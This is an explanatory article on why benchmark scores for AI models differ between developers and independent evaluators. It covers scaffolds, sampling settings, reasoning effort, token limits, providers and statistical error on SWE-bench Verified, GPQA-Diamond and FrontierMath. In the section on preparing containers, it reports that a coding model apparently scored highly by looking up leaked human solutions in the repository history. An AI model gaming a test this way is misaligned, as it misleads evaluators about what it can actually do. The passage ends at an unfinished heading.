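# Why independent benchmark scores differ: scaffolds, settings and API providers

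## How a benchmark score is produced, and what Epoch AI's essay argued

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Companies publish scores when they release a model (developer-reported scores), and outside organisations run the same benchmarks themselves (independent scores). The two sometimes differ. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, tested the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in how the two sides ran the test, but could not say which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and settings.

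Such decisions enter at nearly every step between a task and a score, and following one task through shows where.

### One task from start to finish

The task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It is an agentic benchmark, meaning that the model uses tools over many steps instead of giving one answer. Each problem began as an issue, a bug report or request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, about one of twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the creators of SWE-bench, the older and larger collection, chose the problems. Software developers examined 1,699 candidates, with three reviewing each one, and OpenAI discarded the 68% in which at least one of them saw a serious flaw.

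One problem that survived concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user found that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1) because the code read a variable before giving it a value. SymPy's developers fixed the bug and added a test that runs the function on that expression and checks the result.

An evaluator must first decide which tasks to run. Some of the 500 tasks fail on some machines whatever the model does, for instance because their tests need a network connection. Epoch runs 484 of the 500, while OpenAI ran 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This choice seems to matter little. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page that documents its method, dropping the 16 tasks Epoch excludes would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark's official ranking from 59.9% to 59.8%.

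The evaluator next prepares a container, a small, isolated Linux system, and puts into it the SymPy code as it stood before the fix. A project's stored history normally includes the human solution, so Epoch deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off the network. The environment used to test IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, apparently still contained the later history. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported that the model outscored much larger competitors by looking up the solutions.

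A language model only produces text, in word fragments called tokens. To repair a program, it needs a scaffold (or harness), the software around the model that prompts it, gives it tools, runs its actions and decides when to stop. The evaluator chooses the scaffold, including the wording of the prompt and the list of tools. Epoch's prompt contains the issue, the model's token limit and an instruction not to modify the tests. Its standard scaffold offers a command line and two tools for editing files. SWE-bench, the project that maintains the benchmark, also publishes a ranking in which every model gets only a command line, through a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the structured "tool calls" that models now support, and the maintainers warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily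 comparable.

The scaffold sends the prompt to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, in this case over the internet. Requests to GPT-5 normally go to OpenAI. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may be available from a dozen or more API providers, companies that run models on their own machines and sell access. The evaluator has to choose one provider's hosted version of the model, called an endpoint. The request also includes sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. For many models, it also includes a reasoning effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

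The model replies with an action, such as running the user's example to see the crash. The scaffold runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and calls the API again. Over the next turns the model might open the file, find the line that reads the variable too early, rearrange the code and try the example again. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit, which the evaluator also sets. Epoch allows two million tokens of new text per task and twenty million tokens of text that the provider has kept from earlier turns. A model that goes over must submit its code as it stands.

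In the final step, grading, the evaluator's software runs two groups of hidden tests on the model's changes, known as a patch. The first group, which includes the kernS check, failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second group passed both before and after, and catches patches that break something else. A task counts as solved if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. Hidden tests leave an evaluator little discretion, but other benchmarks leave more. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch's software looks for an answer in the form "Answer: C" and gives no credit without it. Yi-34B-Chat, an older open-weight model, scored 15% under this rule, although guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%.

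When an evaluator changes several of these choices at once, its new scores can stop being comparable with its old ones. In February 2026 Epoch overhauled its scaffold, containers and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose so much that Epoch's default chart now omits all earlier results.

Epoch now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. An audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed found serious faults in 59.4%, and leading models had evidently seen some of the solutions in training. Scores on the benchmark are therefore less useful for judging how well current models can program than for studying how measurement affects results, since so many people have run it in so many ways.

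### How far chance can move a score

A model that attempts the kernS task twice, with nothing changed, may fix the bug once and miss it once. This variation in score is run-to-run noise. Some of it comes from temperature, since above zero the model picks tokens partly at random. Noise remains at temperature zero because computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which requests a machine processes together. In an agentic task, one different token near the start can lead to a different command, then different output, and soon a different approach to the bug.

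In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect by running SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. With one of the scaffolds and a temperature of zero, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. A gain of two or three points on a single run may therefore be luck. The study's three models were open-weight and solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. Scores have less room to vary when a model solves nearly every task on every attempt.

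The small number of tasks is another source of error. Even a model that behaved identically every time would have an uncertain score, because 500 problems are only a sample of those that the benchmark might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of the score is then

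SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. One pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score. For a score of 75% on 500 tasks, p(1 − p) is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Dividing by 500 gives 0.000375, and the square root is 0.0194, or about 1.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 71% to 79%. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond the same score would have a standard error of 3.1 points.

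For a single run, this figure already includes run-to-run noise, so adding the two would count the noise twice. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The formula gives 2.1 points for a single run at that score, and the rest of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Repeating the test reduces only the run-to-run noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question four times halves the variance, and further repeats can remove at most two thirds of the original variance.

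The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful here. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. If a model is unusually good or bad at Django, it will tend to pass or fail those tasks together, and the true standard error will be larger than 1.9 points. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for the grouping.

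When two systems attempt the same tasks, their difference can often be measured more precisely than by treating their scores as separate measurements. For two separate scores near 75%, each with a standard error of 1.9 points, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points (1.9 × √2). But a set that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels out of the difference. Suppose one system solves 375 of the 500 tasks and another solves 390, and they disagree on only 45, of which the second alone solves 30 and the first alone solves 15. The other 455 tasks don't help show which system is better. Calculated from the task-by-task differences, the standard error is 1.3 points, which makes the 3-point lead statistically significant at the usual 5% level, as it would not be if the scores were treated separately.

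Real pairs of models tend to disagree more than that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the paired difference with one run each is about as large as that of a single score. At 75% on 500 tasks, the standard error is then 1.9 points instead of 2.7. Averaging can reduce it much further. When Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging the results of five successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model) raised one run's lead over the other from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. However, a paired comparison requires each system's result on every task, so a reader who has only the two totals must use the standard error of 2.7 points.

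### The essay

A ten-point gap like the one over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is hard to explain by chance alone. In December 2025 Epoch AI published *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay on the other causes. It appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter of short opinion pieces, which do not necessarily reflect the organisation's views. The essay takes up the argument about scaffolds from the article by Florian Brand and Jean-Stanislas Denain, which it calls "our SWE-bench Verified review". OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many API providers, paid for the experiments on its platform, but Epoch kept full editorial control.

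Epoch AI argues that differences in method make it "hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark", and sorts these differences into two groups. Benchmark setup covers how the evaluator runs the test: the prompt and sampling settings, the scaffold, the environment and the scoring. Model access covers what lies between the scaffold and the model: the type of API, any intermediary such as OpenRouter, the provider, and the hardware and software on which the provider runs the model. In the kernS task, the dividing line is the point where the scaffold sends its request. The line is not perfectly clean, since the evaluator chooses the temperature but some providers do not let customers set it. Still, it separates what evaluators control from what they mostly have to take on trust. An evaluator can read the scaffold's code but may see a fault at the provider only as a reply that breaks off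 halfway.

The writers also loosely rank the causes by size, without a common scale. Prompt wording typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple question sets. How a provider splits a model across several processors has a small but measurable effect. The environment usually has little effect on scores unless it is broken or lets the model cheat. When a second model grades the answers or plays a customer, the choice of that model can have a sizable effect. Scaffolds and providers rank highest, and the essay's diagram marks both as "high impact".

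Epoch AI's essay names two different factors as the most important. The part on setup says the choice of scaffold has "the single biggest impact on the overall performance", while the part on access says the "biggest factor of variance" is the provider, "especially for open models". These claims contradict each other as general rankings, but they are easier to reconcile in context. The claim about scaffolds follows figures from SWE-bench Verified, where changing only the scaffold moved two models' scores by more than ten points, and it makes sense as a claim about agentic benchmarks. The claim about providers rests on tests of open-weight models, mostly on GPQA-Diamond, where the model answers questions without tools. It has little bearing on a closed model that only its developer and a few partners sell.

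The essay's opening summary states the second claim more narrowly, calling bugs and instabilities at providers the biggest source of evaluation *errors*. This version is easier to defend because a reply that a provider has cut short is a faulty measurement, while two sound scaffolds can give a model different scores without either result being a mistake. Both the scaffold and the provider affect an open-weight model's score on an agentic benchmark, but the essay's evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, because none of its experiments varied both for the same model on the same tasks.

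## Scaffolds and tools

According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15. Epoch AI does not name the scaffolds behind these figures, and the review it links to for details was published in June 2025, before either model was released. So the figures show that the gap can be large, but not which parts of a scaffold cause it or how common such gaps are. Experiments published in 2026 examined both questions, with conflicting results.

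### What a scaffold controls

At each step, the scaffold assembles the text the model sees, called its context, which can include the results of earlier actions and error messages. The model keeps nothing between steps except what the scaffold puts back into its context, so two scaffolds can give the same model very different information about the same task.

A scaffold's tools can prevent mistakes or cause them. SWE-agent, an earlier scaffold from the team behind SWE-bench, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks each change for coding errors. But in their runs, Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call SWE-agent's tools correctly and failed the task as a result. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% in Epoch's runs, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold, Agentless. Developers optimise their models for some scaffolds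 more than others, so a model can do badly with tools that work well for other models.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran two open-weight models on 107 medical tasks in a purpose-built scaffold whose features could be switched off one at a time. One version hid the tools behind a search function. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would find the right tool but then call it by name, although the scaffold accepted calls only through a wrapper. The scaffold rejected such calls in 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations, and the model used three times as many tokens to reach the same score.

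How a scaffold manages the context matters most on long tasks, because the history of earlier steps can outgrow the space available. Many scaffolds therefore summarise older steps. When Wang and colleagues turned summaries off and limited the context to about 65,000 tokens, Qwen's history overflowed in 67 of 72 attempts at browser tasks, and its score fell from 44% to about 5%. The limit was deliberately tight; with the models' full context sizes, commercial and open-source scaffolds summarised in only 2–5% of attempts.

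Other features help one model and not another. GPT-OSS-120B solved 18% of the browser tasks when the scaffold showed it a running plan. Without the plan, it stopped after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5 and solved almost none. Qwen did equally well with or without the plan.

Scaffolds also affect whether an attempt ends in an answer, so a low score can reflect unanswered questions rather than wrong answers. Wang and colleagues compared five complete scaffolds across five models on calculations and searches of patient records. In eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, scores differed between scaffolds by only 2 to 6 points on the questions that the model answered in every scaffold. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. In one scaffold, ZeroClaw, Qwen ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation attempts.

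The scaffolds that evaluators use range from very small programs to commercial products. mini-SWE-agent gives a model only the Bash command line, so the model must read files, edit them and run tests by typing commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are products for programmers and have broader sets of tools. Claude Code, for example, has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. A simpler scaffold is not always cheaper to run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) attributes differences in cost to the instructions that a scaffold sends with every step, the history it keeps and the number of steps the model takes. On one set of hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds compared.

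### Evidence for large effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, built three scaffolds and ran three models in each, twice, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal scaffold keeps every step in the context, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one summarises older steps, brings back the most relevant ones, offers only tools that suit the task, puts errors in a fixed format and makes up to three attempts at a failed call. The full one adds a self-check after each step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The average scores, in per cent, were:

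| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The researchers measured the scaffold's effect by averaging the variances of the three rows, which gave 18.48. They measured the model's effect the same way using the columns and got 2.37, so scaffold variance was 7.8 times model variance. They found in the logs that models in the minimal scaffold often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke something else. The full scaffold's checks caught failed edits and useless test commands before the model submitted its work.

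Public submissions to SWE-bench Verified vary even more. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at models that different teams had submitted with at least two scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 63.4% across nine scaffolds, whereas the top thirty entries in the whole ranking span only 8.8 points.

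The scaffold alone does not explain these gaps. Teams chose their models and scaffolds together and put in different amounts of work, and some scaffolds generate several solutions and pick one. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the gaps as associations. They also found five cases in which the same scaffold and model appeared more than once. Scores in these cases had a median range of 5.4 points. One range was 23.2 points, presumably because the team had changed the scaffold between submissions. Still, 15.6 points is almost three times the median range.

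Large gaps also occur outside programming. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) varied the scaffold but kept the model and tasks the same on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. According to Wang and colleagues, the accuracy gaps reached 28 points.

### Evidence for small effects

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much less variation between scaffolds. SWE-Bench Pro contains longer programming tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and the second version repairs or removes faulty ones. The researchers ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and in two scaffolds with more tools, Pi and OpenCode. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffolds, calculated before rounding.

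| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

Dan and colleagues also broke down the variation in individual pass-or-fail results. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was unexplained variation between attempts. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

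*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 0 to 8 points, and upgrading the model moved them by 4 to 10. The tests used 50 tasks, so these differences could be noise. However, tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold between scaffolds.

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models score higher in their developers' own scaffolds, using 53 tasks from SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both averaged 75.5% over three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in Codex, and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code. These gaps amount to three and nine attempts out of 159. A score of 75% on 53 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points for a single run, so the results do not show that mini-SWE-agent is better. They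 also show no advantage in score for Codex or Claude Code, which finished sooner and cost more.

### Why the results conflict

The figures of 7.8 and 0.3% are on different scales. The first is the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance in average scores, and the second is a share of the variation in single results. Applying the calculation of Zhang and colleagues to the SWE-Bench Pro V2 scores gives a ratio of about 0.22, so the two experiments conflict even on the same scale. Wang and colleagues calculated the same ratio for their five models and five scaffolds, and got values from 0.18 to 0.64 on four types of medical task.

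Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues picked three with almost identical scores on a public coding ranking, because their argument concerns models of similar ability. This makes model variance, the denominator of the ratio, very small. Three models spaced evenly over 12 points, the median range that Liu and colleagues found between models in the same scaffold, would have a variance of 24, more than the scaffold variance of 18.48. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, by contrast, included one clearly weaker model, Inkling. Without it, the ratio rises from 0.22 to about 0.8, although the remaining differences are so small that noise could account for most of them. On searches of patient records, Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 0.64 for all five models and 1.45 for three of them.

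Stripped-down scaffolds explain another part of the difference. mini-SWE-agent has minimal tools, but its developers intend it as a serious scaffold. Zhang and colleagues instead built their minimal scaffold as a baseline without safeguards, and leaving it out lowers their ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. Their full scaffold may also have held models back, perhaps because it limited them to 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per reply. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% with it, while the older and smaller GPT-5 mini has just under 60% on the benchmark's official ranking.

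Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap in points. Kimi K3 failed 4.0% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in Pi and 2.3% in OpenCode, so a gap of 1.7 points meant nearly twice as many failures. On the 51 hardest tasks, the gaps grow to about 2 points for GLM-5.3, 8 for Kimi K3 and 22 for Inkling, though results from so few tasks are noisy. This ceiling explains the small gaps but not the low ratio, because it shrinks the differences between models too. It also doesn't apply to SWE-Serve, where the models failed about a quarter of the tasks.

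Epoch AI argues that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Inkling fits that claim, since it was the weakest of the three models compared and the only one with a gap above two points. But strong models can also score lower if the scaffold doesn't suit the task. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in several scaffolds. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. A more cautious claim is that strong models do about equally well in any competent scaffold for the task.

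Noise is a poor explanation for the ratio of 7.8, because it adds roughly the same amount to both variances, which tends to pull their ratio towards one. But it weakens the finding that rankings changed with the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues counted six reversals in nine comparisons, and three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one result in 200. Their two runs gave similar ratios, 8.7 and 6.8, but used the same 100 tasks, so the agreement is weak evidence that a different sample of tasks would give a similar ratio. The two runs' scores also never differ by more than one point for any model and scaffold, which is surprisingly close given the run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on five times as many tasks.

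Network access may also contribute to score differences. SWE-Serve and SWE-Bench Pro V2 both blocked the public web, which removes one advantage a scaffold with search tools can have.

### Why more tasks cannot replace more scaffolds

If all models use a scaffold that raises every score by ten points, their order does not change. Most of the scaffold variance in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 16.7 of the 18.5, came from such shifts, which the three models shared. These shifts make it misleading to compare one model's score in a good scaffold with another's in a poor one. A ranking within one scaffold can be misleading for a different reason, because the scaffold may suit some models better than others.

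Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how far this limits a ranking of models. Their measure, reliability, runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the models' underlying abilities. With an unlimited number of tasks, it reaches a ceiling of

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n_a)

where σ²_M is the variance between models in the ability that persists across tasks and scaffolds. σ²_MA is the variance from particular pairings, meaning how much better or worse a model does in a scaffold than its own average and the scaffold's average would predict. n_a is the number of scaffolds in which each model runs. The number of tasks does not appear. The full formula has two further terms in the denominator, σ²_IM / n_i and σ²_IMA,e / (n_i n_a), for variation linked to individual tasks. Both shrink towards zero as the number of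 tasks, n_i, grows.

Suppose that σ²_M and σ²_MA both equal 1. The ceiling on reliability is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 with one scaffold and 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 with two. For a finite test, suppose also that σ²_IM is 1 and the last term is about 3.3, the value Hardy and colleagues use. Reliability is then 0.48 with one scaffold and 50 tasks. Increasing the number of tasks to 500 raises it only to 0.50, whereas running the original 50 in a second scaffold raises it to 0.64 with a fifth as many attempts. Adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of how the models perform in one scaffold, but it cannot show whether they would rank in the same order in another.

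Hardy and colleagues applied the full formula to about 30,000 attempts on nine agentic benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and an unlimited number of tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, too few to measure σ²_MA well. They also depend on which models are compared. If the variances from the two programming experiments are put into the formula unadjusted, reliability with one scaffold is capped at about 0.24 for the three closely matched models of Zhang and colleagues and about 0.88 for those of Dan and colleagues. Both figures are rough because the variances still contain noise and Hardy and colleagues work on a different scale. A single scaffold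 can therefore be enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to rank nearly equal models.

Reliability was much higher, ranging from 0.935 to 0.994, when Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems, each consisting of a model in a particular scaffold. A company choosing a coding assistant needs that kind of ranking because it will use the model and scaffold together. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, and recommends testing leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. It also warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark and makes models harder to compare. A single standard scaffold treats all models alike, but the formula implies that using two or three is safer when models perform similarly.

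A standard scaffold must also leave the important decisions to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) examined a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those steps to the models. They also changed the scoring rule, which had mainly checked the submission's format, so that it compared the data with the correct records. Eight models then scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1.

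## Settings, computing budgets and test machines

With the scaffold fixed, an evaluator must still choose the sampling settings, how much computation each task may use and the machine the model works on. Some of these choices barely change a score, but others explain one of the best-known gaps between a developer's score and an independent one.

### Prompts and sampling settings

GPQA-Diamond is simple to run because everyone uses the same questions and answer options, and an evaluator adds only a prompt and the sampling settings. Even so, Epoch AI compared four popular code libraries that run the benchmark and found that no two had exactly the same defaults. They differ in temperature, the instructions about the answer, and the system message, which is a standing instruction that comes before the question.

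| Library | Temperature | System message | Instructions about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0 (for models behind an API) | None | Think step by step |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | Depends on the model | Think step by step; end with "Answer:" and a letter |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 | None | Give the letter of the chosen option |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | "You are a helpful assistant." | End with "Answer:" and a letter |

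At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next token, while at 1.0 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Epoch tested whether prompts and temperature affect scores by running the open-weight model gpt-oss with several of each, always at high reasoning effort. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant.

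If we treat each average as a single run, the gap between scores of 74% and 80% on 198 questions is not significant at the 5% level. The standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 198), or 3.1 points, for the first score and 2.8 points for the second. The standard error of their difference is √(3.1² + 2.8²), or 4.2 points, and a gap must exceed 1.96 times that, about 8.3 points, to be significant. A six-point gap would need about 376 questions to be significant.

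A paired comparison would be more sensitive, with a standard error of about 3 points by Wang's rule of thumb, which puts a six-point gap right at the threshold. But 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several averages, and the extremes of a group tend to lie further apart than two results chosen in advance. Epoch also saw variation of this size when it kept the implementation the same. Prompts and temperature may still have an effect, because a test with so few questions could easily miss a real difference of several points.

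Settings can lower scores more when they differ from the ones a model is meant to run with. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traced a significant portion of these cases to wrong sampling settings, though it did not say by how many points they lowered the scores. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. A top-p of 0.95 excludes the least likely tokens by limiting each choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. The API also checks that the scaffold sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request.

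Three of the four libraries have default temperatures that differ from the one Moonshot enforces. Epoch's result for gpt-oss therefore doesn't justify using the same defaults for every model.

### Reasoning effort, token limits and tools

Reasoning effort often affects scores much more than the prompt does. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from the nonprofit ARC Prize, compared effort levels for two OpenAI models on the organisation's abstract puzzle benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-1, raising effort from low to medium increased o3's score from 41% to 53% and o4-mini's from 21% to 42%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, both models stayed below 3% at both levels, although medium effort raised o3's cost per task from $1.22 to $2.52.

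At high effort, the models often timed out or returned nothing. o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks. Counting missing answers as failures would give o3 a score of about 30%, lower than its score at low effort, while ignoring them would give it 82%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered were probably easier than the rest.

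An evaluator also decides how many tokens a model may use. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, a model can reason and run Python code before it submits an answer. Epoch's scaffold used to allow 100,000 tokens per problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% with this limit and exceeded it on 3% of the 290 problems. With ten times the budget, GPT-5 scored 29% and never exceeded the limit.

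Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times with the larger budget, so we can estimate how much of the four-point gain could be luck. On average, 5.4% of all the problems were ones that a first run missed and a second run solved. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that it fails once and then succeeds is p(1 − p), so 0.054 is the average of p(1 − p) over all the problems. Dividing by the number of problems, 290, and taking the square root gives a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points. The gain is nearly three times as large, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The problems that ran over the limit can account for at most three of the four points, and chance could easily account for the rest.

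The effect of reasoning effort on the same benchmark is less certain. GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort and 27% at high, but each setting was run only once, so the difference could be noise. Evaluators can also get this setting wrong without noticing. Epoch meant to do the 32 runs at high effort, but a bug in its software caused them to run at medium.

As models reasoned for longer, they exceeded the old limit more often, and Epoch raised it to one million tokens in November 2025. Time limits can also lower scores, though the reduction may be small. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 runs by Dan and colleagues, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's attempts reached the 50-minute limit. In 65 of them, the code it had written by then passed the tests, so the limit accounts for at most 13 failures in 642 tasks, or two percentage points.

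Tools can change which problems a system solves without changing its score much. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, a product that can search the web, 16 times on FrontierMath, and Epoch graded the answers. The system averaged 27% per run, slightly less than GPT-5 with the larger token budget. But it solved 14 problems that no other system had solved in 111 runs, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in its 32 runs. Epoch attributes this to web search, which only ChatGPT Agent had and which could help with problems that require adapting obscure knowledge. ChatGPT Agent also differed from the other systems in more than its tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web search.

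### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch had put earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2% (Fortune, 2025). After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10% on April 18 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The 15-point gap is about four times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it.

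OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems had not known this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI owned the 300 main problems and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. This made some people suspicious of the 25% figure. But access does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and it does not by itself explain the lower score in Epoch's test, because OpenAI had access to most of those problems too.

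*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's page on the original version of the benchmark, suggests three possible causes for the difference in scores: OpenAI might have used more computation, a more powerful scaffold or a different set of problems. The released model might also have differed from the one in the announcement.

ARC Prize had tested o3-preview, the December version. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. Dataconomy reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use.

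OpenAI also confirmed the difference in computation. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, attributed the score of over 25% to aggressive settings for test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI later told ARC Prize that this much computation was not available with the released model. OpenAI did not say how much it had used on FrontierMath, but results on ARC-AGI-1 suggest how much extra computation could raise a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3-preview scored 75.7% in its lower-compute configuration and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

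A similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model, also suggests that the amount of computation affects scores. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run. In a reply to the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, he described the reasoning as extremely long and said that the model used the extra length to catch its own mistakes. He also pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of o3 contained two scores, one of at least 25% and one of at most 10%. Epoch's result was therefore close to OpenAI's lower figure, which had received much less attention.

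The change in problems can explain only part of the gap. Epoch tested o3 on 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. A score of 25% on the earlier set means 45 solved problems. If the later set included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would still score 15.5%. Nobody has confirmed that OpenAI used a stronger scaffold. No published test changed only the model or only the amount of computation, so how many of the 15 points each accounts for is unknown.

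Neither score is comparable with current results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that the new version Epoch released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### The test machine

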